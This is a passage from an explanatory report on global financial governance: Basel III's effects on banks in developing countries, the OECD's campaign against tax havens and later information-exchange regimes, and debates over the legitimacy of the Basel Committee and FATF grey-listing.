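| Unrated small business with sales of €5 million (1%) | 85% | $6.80 | 64% | $5.10 |

Using models does not always reduce the capital a bank must hold. If the unrated firm had a 5% chance of default, the formula would require $10.70 of capital. A bank with many such borrowers would have no reason to ask for permission to use models.

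Basel III also limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own methods to calculate risk-weighted assets. The result cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard methods would give. In an example from the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's own methods give risk-weighted assets of 76, and the standard methods give 140. The floor is 101.5, so the bank needs capital of about 8.1 instead of 6.1.

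### Few firms have credit ratings

Many countries outside the Basel Committee have no rating agency of their own, and the global agencies rate only the largest companies there, according to a policy brief from the University of Oxford (2018). Most large borrowers therefore get a risk weight of 100%, whether they are sound or close to failing. A weak firm may be better off unrated, since a rating below BB− would raise its risk weight to 150%.

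In countries that do not use ratings, banks may instead apply a risk weight of 65% to a firm they judge able to repay even in bad times, but only if the firm or its parent has securities listed on a recognised exchange. Few borrowers therefore qualify in countries where few companies are listed.

The lack of ratings does little direct harm, because unrated company loans keep the 100% risk weight that Basel I gave ordinary company loans. But a country may take on the burden of a longer rulebook without measuring the risk of its company loans much better.

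### Supervisors struggle to check banks' models

Suppose a bank puts the unrated firm's chance of default at 0.25% instead of 1%. The capital it needs for the loan falls from $6.60 to $3.50, and the supervisor will find it hard to prove the estimate wrong. If the bank has 200 such loans, each with a 1% chance of default, it will average two defaults a year, but if the firms default independently, there is still about a 13% chance of a year with none. To be sure, the supervisor would need many years of records and specialists whom banks can usually hire away by paying more.

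The G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on international finance, recommends the standard weights where data or supervisory capacity are lacking (*Making Basel Work for EMDEs*, 2019). The problem with models is the easiest to avoid, because the Basel framework does not require any country to allow them.

### The risk weights miss some of the main dangers

The risk weight on a loan does not depend on the bank's other loans. A bank needs $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to a thousand unrelated firms without ratings, and the same $8 million to lend it all to one family's companies. If those companies fail and repay half, the bank loses $50 million. Another Basel standard normally caps a bank's lending to one group of connected borrowers at 25% of its core capital. To enforce the cap, the supervisor has to find out who really owns the borrowers and be willing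 to confront those owners.

The Basel Committee raises risk weights to cover currency risk on loans to individuals, but not on loans to companies. A borrower who owes dollars but earns local currency must repay twice as much in local terms if the currency loses half its value. The risk weight on such a loan to an individual rises by half, up to a maximum of 150%, so an ordinary consumer loan goes from 75% to 112.5%.

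The rules can also encourage banks to lend to their own government. National supervisors may reduce the risk weight on government debt, even to zero, if both the debt and the bank's funding for it are in local currency. At a zero weight, a bank can buy government bonds without needing more capital under the risk-based rules, which suits a government short of money. Ghana's banks took heavy losses on government bonds when the country restructured its domestic debt in 2023.

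Governments also influence who gets loans. *Room to Manoeuvre* (Jones, Beck and Knaack, 2018) describes how Bolivia's finance ministry added interest-rate caps and sectoral lending targets to a draft law that also provided for Basel II's advanced methods. A loan's risk weight is the same whether the bank chose the borrower or lent to meet a target.

Supervisors can demand extra capital for any of these risks, but they have to rely on their own judgement and political backing, which are often weak where banks lend to powerful people.

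### Liquidity rules assume that bonds are easy to sell

Basel III requires banks to hold enough cash or easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. In a country with a small financial market, government bonds may be almost the only such asset available. The G-24 warns that these bonds can lose much of their value in a crisis, just as people rush to exchange local money for foreign currency.

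A bank that expects withdrawals of $100 million over those 30 days meets the requirement if it holds government bonds worth $100 million. If a crisis then cuts the bonds' price by 30%, selling them all leaves the bank $30 million short. It may also be unable to buy the dollars its customers want. The central bank can lend it local currency against the bonds, but cannot create dollars.

### How foreign banks bring the rules with them

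Basel III can affect a country that never adopts it. It may change how much banks in rich countries lend abroad, and foreign banks' local affiliates are also subject to the rules of their parent banks' home countries (Beck and Rojas-Suarez 2019, *Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets and Developing Economies*).

Supervisors in rich countries apply capital rules to a whole banking group, including its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a European bank's subsidiary holds $100 of local-currency bonds issued by a government rated B. The host country gives the bonds a risk weight of zero, so the subsidiary needs no capital for them. The parent's supervisor may accept that weight or apply the standard weight of 100%, which would require the group to hold $8 of capital. According to VoxEU's *Making Basel III work*, global banks mostly use their own models for government debt. These models could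 also produce a higher weight than the host country's.

The subsidiary then has a reason to demand a higher interest rate or buy fewer bonds, while local banks face no such cost. If foreign banks are important buyers, the government may have to pay more to borrow, and other interest rates in the country may rise too.

A similar rule affects loans from abroad to local banks without credit ratings. The standard risk weight for a loan to a sound unrated bank is 40%, but if the loan is in foreign currency, the weight normally cannot be lower than that of the borrowing bank's government. If that government is rated B, the capital a lender needs for a $100 loan rises from $3.20 to $8, however well the borrowing bank is run. The Committee exempts certain short-term trade commitments from this rule.

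### Effects on small firms, infrastructure and trade

The University of Oxford brief warns that Basel II and III could lead banks to lend less to small firms, infrastructure projects and traders. It bases this warning on how the rules work, not on measured changes in lending, and calls for more research.

The weights alone probably have a modest effect on small firms. If capital costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than deposits do, the $6.80 of capital behind a $100 loan to a small business adds about 0.7 percentage points to the interest rate the bank must charge to cover its costs. Under Basel I, which gave the loan a weight of 100%, capital would have added 0.8 points. For a top-rated company, capital now adds less than 0.2 points. That gives such companies a bigger advantage than before, but a poor country has few of them for banks to lend to instead. Banks are more likely to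 turn to government bonds with a weight of zero.

A Financial Stability Board (FSB) evaluation published in 2019 found that the reforms that followed the financial crisis did no general harm to lending to small firms. In some countries, banks that started with the least capital slowed this lending compared with other banks, but the effect was mostly temporary. The FSB relied mainly on evidence from its own members, none of which is a low-income country, so the finding is only weak reassurance for the poorest countries.

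Infrastructure has a clearer disadvantage in the rules. An unrated loan to a project such as a power plant has a standard risk weight of 130% until the project is operating and 100% afterwards. The weight falls to 80% for a high-quality project, but only if the main customer is a government, a public body or a company with a weight of 80% or lower, so a plant that sells to an unrated private electricity company would not qualify. Basel III also requires banks to fund long-term loans with more stable money, which is scarce in many developing countries.

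Even so, an FSB evaluation in 2018 found no significant harm to the amount or cost of infrastructure finance. Economic conditions and government policy mattered much more than the reforms. But the largest global banks had shortened their loans, which matters for a road or dam that takes decades to pay for itself.

There is less evidence on trade finance. A bank that issues a short-term letter of credit for $100 counts it as a $20 loan, so it needs $1.60 of capital if the importer has no rating. The University of Oxford brief suggests that the 72.5% floor could make letters of credit more expensive. But the floor affects only banks that use models, so any price increase would come mainly from large international banks.

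### The case for adopting parts of Basel III

Banks in many developing countries need more capital than banks in rich ones. A country that exports one or two commodities can see many borrowers fail at once when prices fall, and its government may be unable to afford a rescue. Most poorer countries already set higher minimums than Basel III does, so adopting the Basel minimum would not strengthen their banks. The main drawback of the rules is their complexity, which can take supervisors away from more urgent work, such as forcing banks to deal with bad loans.

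Some simple parts of Basel III would still help. Suppose a bank reports capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets, but almost a third of that capital is future tax relief, which is of little use to a failing bank because it can be used only if the bank makes profits. Basel III's stricter definition of capital lowers the ratio to about 7%, below the minimum. The leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, also covers government bonds with a risk weight of zero.

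*From Basel I to Basel III*, an IMF working paper (Ferreira, Jenkinson and Wilson 2019), recommends that developing economies adopt the main elements of the Basel standards and adapt them to their banks, data and supervisors. *Mind the gap* (Beck, Jones and Knaack 2019) also favours stronger bank regulation in poorer countries but doubts that the Basel standards are the most effective way to achieve it.

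In 2011 the FSB, the IMF and the World Bank advised countries with weak supervision and few international banking links to meet the Core Principles first. Beck and colleagues object that this leaves regulators without a convincing way to show foreigners that their banks are sound. The objection is fair, but announcing complex rules that a supervisor cannot enforce would not make the banks sound.

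### Simpler rules in practice

Proportionality means adjusting a standard to the size and complexity of the banks it governs. Kenya, for example, has adopted Basel II's standard methods but not those that rely on banks' internal models. It took only two parts of Basel III: the stricter definition of capital and the conservation buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones.

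Kenya's rules are simpler than Basel III's but no weaker. Its banks must hold total capital, including the buffer, of at least 14.5% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 10.5% under Basel III. Instead of following the 30-day liquidity rule, they must hold liquid assets worth at least 20% of their deposits and other short-term debts. Jones and colleagues think Kenya's liquidity rules arguably suit its banks better than Basel III's. Beck and colleagues report that regulators in the Philippines adjusted the risk weights on loans to small and medium-sized firms so that banks would have less reason to avoid making them.

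The Basel Committee published voluntary advice on proportionality in 2022, and its *Application of proportionality* (2026) restates the general considerations. The Committee accepts that a country with simple banks may use an earlier or modified version of the Basel framework, or simpler rules. Simple rules distinguish less well between safe and risky loans, so they should require more capital. For example, a regulator could apply a risk weight of 100% to all company loans, including those to top-rated firms.

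The Committee also calls proportionality a "stepping stone" towards its standards. That makes sense for a growing financial centre, but less sense for a country whose banks will stay small and local. Basel II included a simplified method designed with developing countries in mind, but Beck and colleagues noted that, as of 2019, the Committee had not updated it for Basel III.

In a 2020 survey of 90 jurisdictions by the World Bank and Basel Committee, more than 80% applied simplified or otherwise adjusted standards to at least part of their banking system. About half of these set different rules for different groups of banks, but no low-income country did.

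Most regulators using such rules said the rules had made supervision easier, and over 40% said they had reduced banks' costs. Others reported higher costs, partly because banks needed new procedures and computer systems. None said the rules had made their banking system less stable, but fewer than a quarter had assessed whether the rules worked.

### Whether a country that adapts the rules still counts as compliant

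A country can bar banks from using their own risk models and still comply with the Basel framework, as long as it applies the standard methods. If it drops or rewrites other parts, it no longer applies the full framework, but non-members never promised to do so, and the Committee does not review their compliance.

IMF and World Bank assessors hold a country to the Basel capital rules only if it has declared that it has adopted them. A regulator that adopts half of Basel III but says it has adopted the standard therefore risks a worse grade than one that presents its rules as its own. The Basel Committee's advice on proportionality does not reduce this risk, because assessors are not supposed to use it.

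Members can also adapt the rules to some extent. Indonesia wrote simplified rules on securitisation, the bundling of loans into tradable bonds, because its banks did very little of it. Reviewers noted many differences from the Basel text but graded the rules "largely compliant".

In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", partly because they required less capital for loans to small firms than the Basel standard did. The EU kept that lower requirement, and its banks did not lose access to foreign markets.

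A small non-member that gave the same discount would not break any promise, but it would have more trouble than the EU persuading foreigners that its banks were sound. Foreign banks and supervisors know the EU's rules well because they do a lot of business there. They have less reason to study a small country's rules, and may ask only whether it has adopted Basel III.

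## The OECD tax haven list and the resistance of small states

Small countries cannot defy a club as easily as the EU can, but they once helped make the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) retreat. The OECD, which had 29 mostly rich members in 1998, tried to treat tax havens much as the FATF treated countries with weak laws against money laundering, by naming them and threatening sanctions. It gave up much of this plan in 2001 but achieved much of it after 2009.

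### The 1998 report

A German saver in the 1990s could keep money at a bank in a place with no income tax and strict secrecy, and the German tax office would probably never learn about the interest. Companies could book profits there too. Most OECD members agreed in *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998) that these practices drained other countries' revenue and shifted the tax burden onto wages and consumption. They limited the project to business that can easily move between countries, such as finance, and left out tax breaks for factories.

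Under the OECD's criteria, a tax haven charged little or no tax on the relevant income and usually met at least one of three other conditions: it did not give other governments information about taxpayers, its tax rules were opaque, or it let companies register without doing substantial business there. The OECD used a separate category, "harmful preferential regimes", for tax breaks in countries that raised significant revenue from income tax, as its own members did. It made this distinction because it considered havens unlikely to cooperate, since they had no income tax revenue to protect.

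Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained and declared that the report did not bind them. Luxembourg suspected the real aim was to abolish bank secrecy. Switzerland, which had considered a veto, objected that treating low tax rates as a sign of harm protected high-tax countries. It also predicted that a "selective and repressive" approach would give offshore centres no reason to cooperate.

The OECD held three regional seminars with non-members while preparing the report. The participants it named did not include any of the places it later listed as tax havens.

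### The list of 2000

The OECD began with 47 possible tax havens and cleared six. It left another six off its list, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, because they promised in advance to change. The OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) named the remaining 35, among them the Bahamas, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Panama and eight British territories.

The listed places had until 31 July 2001 to promise to end their harmful practices by the end of 2005. Any that did not would go onto a second list, of uncooperative havens. Members could then tax payments to those places, refuse tax deductions for dealings with them, cancel tax treaties and reconsider non-essential aid.

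The OECD also identified 47 potentially harmful tax breaks in its members' own systems, but members had until April 2003 to fix them, nearly two years after havens could first face sanctions. The members judged the results themselves. By 2004, according to USINFO (2004), they had abolished or were abolishing 18 of the tax breaks, had amended 14, and had decided that another 13 were harmless. The last two, one Swiss and one from Luxembourg, were still under discussion.

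### How the small states fought back

According to Vlcek's *Small States and the Challenge of Sovereignty* (2006), small states argued that each country had the right to choose its own taxes, that the OECD was the wrong place to settle the matter, and that its members did not follow the rules they wanted to impose. The United States, for instance, did not tax the interest that many foreigners earned in its banks, and Delaware sold shell companies much as the Channel Islands did. The OECD had also never listed Singapore. Even the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against havens, observed in *Identifying Tax Havens* (2007) that the list consisted essentially of small jurisdictions.

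The small states had few tax experts and little influence individually, so they organised. Many belonged to the Commonwealth, an association mainly of former British colonies that also included four OECD members. In January 2001 Barbados hosted a joint Commonwealth and OECD meeting with more than 160 participants. The meeting set up a working group of six OECD members and seven non-members, with Australia and Barbados as joint chairs. The Pacific Islands Forum also held talks with the OECD.

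In March, 13 jurisdictions set up the International Tax and Investment Organisation (ITIO), which also admitted territories such as the Cayman Islands that larger bodies often left out. The Commonwealth later published a book of studies on the dispute, including two on whether the OECD's sanctions would break world trade rules.

### Washington changes its position

The Clinton administration had backed the project, and in June 2000 Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers called identifying the havens a "crucial step", according to the U.S. Treasury. Opponents had a more sympathetic audience once George W. Bush took office in January 2001. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, a lobby group, led a campaign against the project, according to Heritage's *The OECD Pulls A Bait-and-Switch On the U.S. Treasury*. They warned that high-tax countries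 would use information exchange to force changes in American tax and privacy law.

On 10 May 2001 the new US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, came out against much of the project. He wrote in the Washington Times that he was "troubled by the underlying premise that low tax rates are somehow suspect", according to The Royal Gazette's *Row erupts over OECD hit list*. Taylor (2001) reports that the EU's tax commissioner publicly regretted the change in the US position.

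The United States still wanted help catching its own tax evaders. In *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*, O'Neill described a Cayman bank with more than 1,000 depositors. The man who ran it said over 95% of them were American. The tax authorities had convicted more than 20 clients only because he cooperated. O'Neill wanted the OECD to concentrate on getting havens to answer specific requests for information.

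In its November progress report, the OECD (2001) granted most of what O'Neill had asked for. It would no longer call a haven uncooperative on the grounds that companies did no real business there. It moved the deadline for promises to 28 February 2002 and agreed that joint sanctions would not apply to havens earlier than to members with harmful tax breaks. The ITIO welcomed the end of the business test, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *OECD Progress Report ITIO Still Questions Level Playing Field* (2001). Belgium and Portugal abstained, and Luxembourg complained that the project had moved further from its original goal.

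The promise of equal treatment did the most to weaken the threat of sanctions, because the OECD was unlikely to organise them against Luxembourg or Switzerland, which had both said the project did not bind them. A haven could now make a commitment at little risk, and several made theirs conditional on OECD members meeting the same standard. *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens* (Makhlouf 2002) announced the second list in April 2002. By then, 31 jurisdictions had made commitments and only seven remained to be named. Vlcek notes that Antigua and Barbuda and another Caribbean country reportedly suspended their commitments in 2003. The OECD never imposed joint sanctions.

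### Argument or American power

Jason Sharman, in *Havens in a Storm* (2006), argues that the small states won through rhetoric. The OECD relied on its reputation as a body of impartial experts, which made it vulnerable to charges of bullying and hypocrisy. *The OECD and the lost battle to impose sanctions on tax havens* (LSE Business Review, 2016) summarises his account and reports that critics forced the OECD to defend tax competition and to rename its target "harmful tax practices". Sharman reasons that these arguments would have made little difference if economic power had decided the matter.

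The timing favours the explanation based on American power. The OECD published its list in 2000 despite the charge of hypocrisy, to which two of its own members had contributed. It dropped the business test and the early sanctions only after O'Neill objected, and it kept the exchange of information on request, which Washington wanted. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *What Is the U.S. Position on Offshore Tax Havens?* (2001), said the effort had been making progress until O'Neill's announcement. Vlcek, who is sympathetic to the small states, also calls American policy pivotal.

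The small states' arguments still mattered. O'Neill told the Senate that the unequal deadlines were unfair to non-members, one of the small states' main complaints, and that all the G7 countries supported correcting them. Without those arguments, the United States might have dropped the business test and left the deadlines alone. The small states had also begun joint talks with the OECD before the Bush administration took office. The change of administration made the retreat possible, but the small states probably influenced its terms.

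### Why the FATF's list had more effect

Ten places, including the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and Panama, appeared on both the FATF's list and the OECD's in June 2000, which makes it possible to compare how the same governments responded to each club. By June 2001 those three had done enough to get off the FATF's list. But the Bahamas and Panama made no commitment to the OECD until the spring of 2002, and Liechtenstein made none until 2009.

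Banks had reason to act on the FATF's list because they feared fines, but no regulator fined a bank for doing business with a low-tax country, and many banks profited from such business. The OECD's sanctions depended on each member government changing its own tax rules.

A financial centre also stood to lose less business by complying with the FATF than with the OECD. It could check its customers' identities and still keep most of them, but many would leave if it reported them to the tax authorities in their home countries. Few governments would defend money laundering, whereas low taxes were legal and had defenders inside the OECD.

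American support was the other main difference, and probably the most important. In 2009 low taxes were still legal and giving up secrecy was still expensive, but the United States was again pressuring havens, and this time they gave in.

### The second attempt

The financial crisis left governments short of revenue, and a scandal at UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, showed how much they were losing to tax evasion. In February 2009 UBS admitted helping Americans evade tax, paid $780 million and agreed to give the US government some clients' names. In March, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium dropped their objections to the OECD standard on exchanging information.

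On 2 April 2009, as G20 leaders met in London, the OECD published new lists. Four countries had not promised to meet the standard: Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay. All four made the promise within days. Another 38 places had promised to meet the standard but had not yet done so, including four OECD members (Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland). Including OECD members made the charge of hypocrisy harder to sustain, although Hong Kong and Macau, two Chinese territories, were mentioned only in a footnote.

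A jurisdiction could reach the OECD's top list by signing 12 agreements to exchange tax information. Monaco signed some of its agreements with Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which were unlikely to request much information from it.

The OECD also rebuilt its Global Forum, which had begun as a place for members and cooperative havens to talk. Since September 2009 it has admitted other jurisdictions on an equal footing, and it now has more than 170 members. Members first review each other's laws, then how well they exchange information in practice. Former targets therefore help judge compliance with a standard that the OECD mostly wrote. In 2016 a leak from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca cast doubt on the ratings, because the Forum had rated most of the financial centres the firm used "largely compliant". But the LSE Business Review points out that the leaked records show the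 firm's clients had been closing their offshore companies rapidly since 2009.

The basic weakness of exchanging information on request is that a tax office must already suspect someone before it can ask. The United States avoided this problem with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, which requires foreign banks to find their American customers and report their accounts every year. If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30% of certain payments to it, such as interest on American bonds. Few international banks could accept that, so their governments changed secrecy laws to let them report.

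Once banks had systems for reporting Americans' accounts, other governments asked for the same information about their own residents. In 2014 the OECD adopted the Common Reporting Standard. A bank in Jersey now reports a French customer's balance and interest to the Jersey authorities, who pass them to France each year without being asked. Exchanges began in 2017, and in 2023 they covered about 134 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion. The United States has not joined, and under its own agreements it sends some partners details of interest but not account balances.

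### Whether offshore deposits fell or moved

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used BIS data to study the agreements signed after the G20 summit. When a haven signed one with a saver's home country, deposits from that country in the haven fell by about 11%. But at first savers mostly moved the money to havens that had no agreement with their country, so the least cooperative havens gained deposits.

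Automatic exchange of account information left depositors fewer places to hide money from tax authorities. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found that it cut foreigners' deposits in havens by more than a tenth, though deposits in the United States seem to have grown. An OECD working paper by O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019) put the fall at 22%. These studies measure bank deposits, so they can miss money that moved into other assets. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) estimate that about a quarter of the money that left havens went into British property.

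The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimates that households still hold offshore wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP, but that the untaxed share of that wealth has fallen from nearly all of it to about a quarter. If that is roughly right, automatic exchange achieved far more than the threats of 2000. The estimate is uncertain because nobody observes evasion directly.

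### The EU's list

In December 2017 the EU published its own list of 17 uncooperative tax jurisdictions. It does not assess its member states for the list. Oxfam, the charity, calculated that Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands would have failed the EU's criteria. The EU replies that its members face stricter scrutiny under EU law.

The EU also revived the business test that the OECD had dropped in 2001. Under threat of listing, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Jersey and others passed laws that from 2019 required certain companies to have local staff, offices and spending. The OECD adopted a similar standard for places with little or no corporate tax.

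In October 2025 the EU's list named 11 jurisdictions: American Samoa, Anguilla, Fiji, Guam, Palau, Panama, Russia, Samoa, Trinidad and Tobago, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu. Three of these are American territories. The EU has never listed the United States itself, although the country has not joined automatic exchange.

### The minimum tax and the UN talks

The dispute has since moved to company taxes. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational groups. If a group's subsidiary in a haven pays no tax, the haven can collect the 15% itself, or other countries can collect it from the rest of the group. Havens therefore gain little by refusing to collect the tax, and Barbados and Bermuda have raised their taxes on such groups.

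The United States was better able than small states to refuse the minimum tax rules. In 2025 Congress considered a new tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The G7 then offered a compromise, and in January 2026 the wider group agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the parts that let other countries collect the difference when a company pays less than the minimum. Countries where these groups have subsidiaries can still charge those subsidiaries the minimum tax.

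Developing countries, led by African governments, have taken international tax to the United Nations, where each country has one vote. In November 2023 the General Assembly voted 125 to 48 to start work on a tax convention, with most OECD members opposed. Negotiators aim to finish a text in 2027. ICLE, an American research centre that favours tax competition, urges governments to reject both the convention and the minimum tax.

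The UN gives small states the equal vote they lacked in the OECD, but that vote may not protect tax havens. Many of the countries behind the proposed UN tax convention want to collect more tax from multinationals and wealthy people, which would mean less business for offshore centres. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

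## Objections to the clubs' legitimacy, and the replies

Small states won concessions from the OECD partly by arguing that it had no right to decide how they taxed. Critics of the Basel Committee and the FATF likewise question the clubs' legitimacy rather than their power. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right if it is morally justified in making rules and penalising those who break them, and if the people who face the rules have a reason to follow each one whether or not they like it. A Kenyan bank supervisor who thinks a particular FATF rule is pointless still has some reason to enforce it if the FATF is legitimate, but if the FATF is only powerful, the supervisor's one reason is to get Kenya off the grey list.

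Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) separates two ways of justifying authority. Input-oriented arguments hold that people should obey rules that express their own preferences. Output-oriented arguments hold that they should obey rules that serve their common interest and solve problems they could not solve alone. A club that gives most countries no vote has a weak input-oriented justification, so its defenders rely mainly on output. But Scharpf also includes protection against abuse of power in output-oriented legitimacy, so good results on average are not enough to justify a club's authority.

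Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments are dictatorships with no authority to pass on by consenting, and a weak democracy hardly consents freely if staying out would seriously harm it. The same applies to a government that commits to a FATF action plan because it fears the consequences of refusing. They also reject global democracy as a test, because the conditions for it do not exist. They ask instead whether an institution respects basic human rights, delivers benefits that no feasible alternative could match, follows its own procedures and gives outsiders the information they need to challenge it. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, likewise argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are not democratic.

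### Rules made without a vote

No low-income country has a seat in either club, and South Africa is the only African member of each. The FATF's principles state that it depends on the regional bodies' input as much as on its own members'. In *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a briefing for the anti-corruption centre U4, Maslen (2023) found little public information on how this works in practice, partly because the FATF meets behind closed doors. Moraes, a scholar Maslen cites, concluded that the regional bodies mostly monitor compliance and have much less influence on the standards. But they can shape their own work. After Namibia's representative raised poaching, the eastern and southern African body studied how criminals launder the proceeds of wildlife crime.

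A better reply than pointing to consultation is that national decisions can also harm foreigners who had no vote on them. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France. Similarly, a haven's secrecy laws can hide money stolen from people in other countries. This justifies some outside pressure over money laundering. It is a much weaker justification for pressure over the capital of a small bank that lends only at home, because the bank's failure would hardly affect foreigners.

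The clubs can also admit more countries. In 2009 the Basel Committee grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27, adding Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, among others. The newcomers probably influenced some details. Basel III's liquidity rules make special provision for countries with too few government bonds, which helped Australia, another new member. The rules also let supervisors accept Islamic bonds as liquid assets, which matters in Saudi Arabia and Indonesia.

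Basel III, however, mainly addressed weaknesses that the crisis had exposed in the older members' banks. The Committee also did not update Basel II's simplified method for developing countries. Large emerging economies are poor representatives of the countries still outside the Committee, since China's and Brazil's supervisors have far more staff than Malawi's and oversee banks with business abroad.

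### Members that miss their own standards

In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on identifying company owners. Congress then passed a law requiring most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, and in March 2024 the FATF raised the rating to largely compliant. A year later FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from the reporting requirement, though banks must still ask about ownership when a company first opens an account.

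Basel Committee members have also been slow to apply the final part of Basel III, which they agreed to introduce by January 2023. American regulators' proposals of March 2026 scrapped a stricter plan from 2023, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new plan would cut capital requirements by about 5%, while an earlier version might have raised them by 20%, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial portal CFi.CN. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal set no deadline for banks. By 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

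The EU began applying most of the package in January 2025 but twice postponed the part on trading risks, to January 2027. Britain chose January 2027 as its starting date. Each government cited the others' delays, because none wanted its banks to face a cost that foreign competitors avoided.

Defenders of the clubs can answer that soft law is meant to leave room for domestic politics, and that an elected government that postpones a Basel rule is using a freedom non-members also have. This answer is fair for bank capital, where nobody lists a country for being late, but less convincing for money laundering. Buchanan and Keohane doubt the legitimacy of an institution whose conduct departs badly from its stated procedures or goals. One of their examples is the IMF in the 1990s, which relaxed its loan conditions for countries with powerful patrons. The FATF has not formally excused the United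 States, but a small state that repealed its ownership law a year after earning a better rating would have much more to fear from foreign banks.

### Who ends up on the grey list

Maslen reports that after the FATF grey-listed Morocco in 2021, local experts asked why Luxembourg was not on the list. Of the 18 jurisdictions now on the list, only Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are high-income, and none has its own FATF seat.

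Over the longer record, too, the FATF has listed a larger share of non-members than of members. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted 87 countries that the FATF had listed at some point up to June 2025. At least five were members in their own right when listed: Greece, Turkey, Argentina, Iceland and South Africa. These five are about one in eight of the FATF's 38 member jurisdictions, while the rest of the 87 are about half of all non-members.

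This does not prove favouritism, because members tend to have better-funded police and supervisors. A fair test would compare countries with similar scores. Three members, Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, did badly enough in their last full evaluations to face review, and the FATF listed all three, although Iceland is rich. The United States was far from the thresholds in 2016, with about ten poor ratings on its laws, compared with the 20 that would have led to referral, and poor ratings on three of the 11 outcomes. Membership therefore does not protect a country whose scores are bad enough. To find out whether it gives a smaller advantage, researchers would have to follow every country that crossed a threshold and compare how many members and non-members avoided listing during the observation period.

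The FATF's scoring itself may favour large financial centres. A rule that lets owners hide behind companies earns a country one poor rating, whether the country has a thousand companies or millions. The FATF could apply its thresholds fairly and still list Haiti but not a country through which far more dirty money passes. The FATF's 2024 relief for the poorest countries does not address this.

### Pakistan, the UAE and Russia

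In the South African opinion article *The FATF as a Tool of Geopolitical Coercion*, Roomanay argues that Western governments use the grey list to discipline non-aligned states. The article offers no data, and the list has included several Western allies, such as Turkey, Croatia and Bulgaria, which were all NATO members when the FATF listed them. Politics could still affect individual decisions, and three cases help to show where.

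The FATF's 2018 listing of Pakistan began with a nomination by the United States and Britain rather than a poor evaluation. France and Germany supported the nomination, and China dropped its initial objection. In 2021 India's foreign minister credited the Indian government's efforts with keeping Pakistan on the list. But the APG's evaluation, published in 2019, found Pakistan partially compliant or non-compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations and rated it low on ten of the 11 outcomes. Those scores would have led to a review without any nomination. Pakistan therefore probably deserved to be listed, with its rivals mainly influencing the timing.

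India's influence also has limits. Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026) reported that India complained at the October 2026 meeting that Pakistan had failed to act against Masood Azhar, the head of a militant group. The FATF's chief replied that Pakistan was taking measures, and the plenary did not return Pakistan to the list.

The UAE is a wealthy American partner, yet the FATF listed it in March 2022. It left the list after 23 months, faster than Monaco or Pakistan. Critics called this premature, and the European Parliament at first refused to remove the UAE from the EU's own high-risk list. The later allegations about Iranian money at two banks give those critics some support. But Malta and Iceland each left in about a year, so the UAE's exit was not unusually fast for a country with money to spend on reforms. Either lobbying or competence could explain it.

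The FATF's suspension of Russia over the invasion of Ukraine was openly political, since Russia's 2019 evaluation had left it well clear of the listing thresholds. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia too, and the FATF has refused. China and India are members, and either could block a listing under the consensus rule. Despite the suspension, the Bank of Russia posted the FATF's June 2026 grey list on its website.

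Consensus therefore makes it harder to use listing to attack a country that has allies among the members, but it gives less protection to a country without them, even if the grounds for listing it are genuine.

### Charities and government critics

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF told countries to make sure that terrorists could not abuse charities. Some governments have since used that concern against organisations they dislike. *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space* (Reimer, 2026), a study published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes two ways they do it.

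Governments cite the FATF to justify laws against foreign-funded groups. Slovakia's government presented restrictions on charities as fulfilling FATF recommendations, before the constitutional court struck them down. A bill introduced in Hungary in 2025 would have made banks look for foreign donations and treat senior charity staff as high-risk customers, as they do politicians. Hungary's bankers' association objected that banks could not comply. In March 2026 Georgia made money laundering a more serious offence if its purpose is political activity related to the country.

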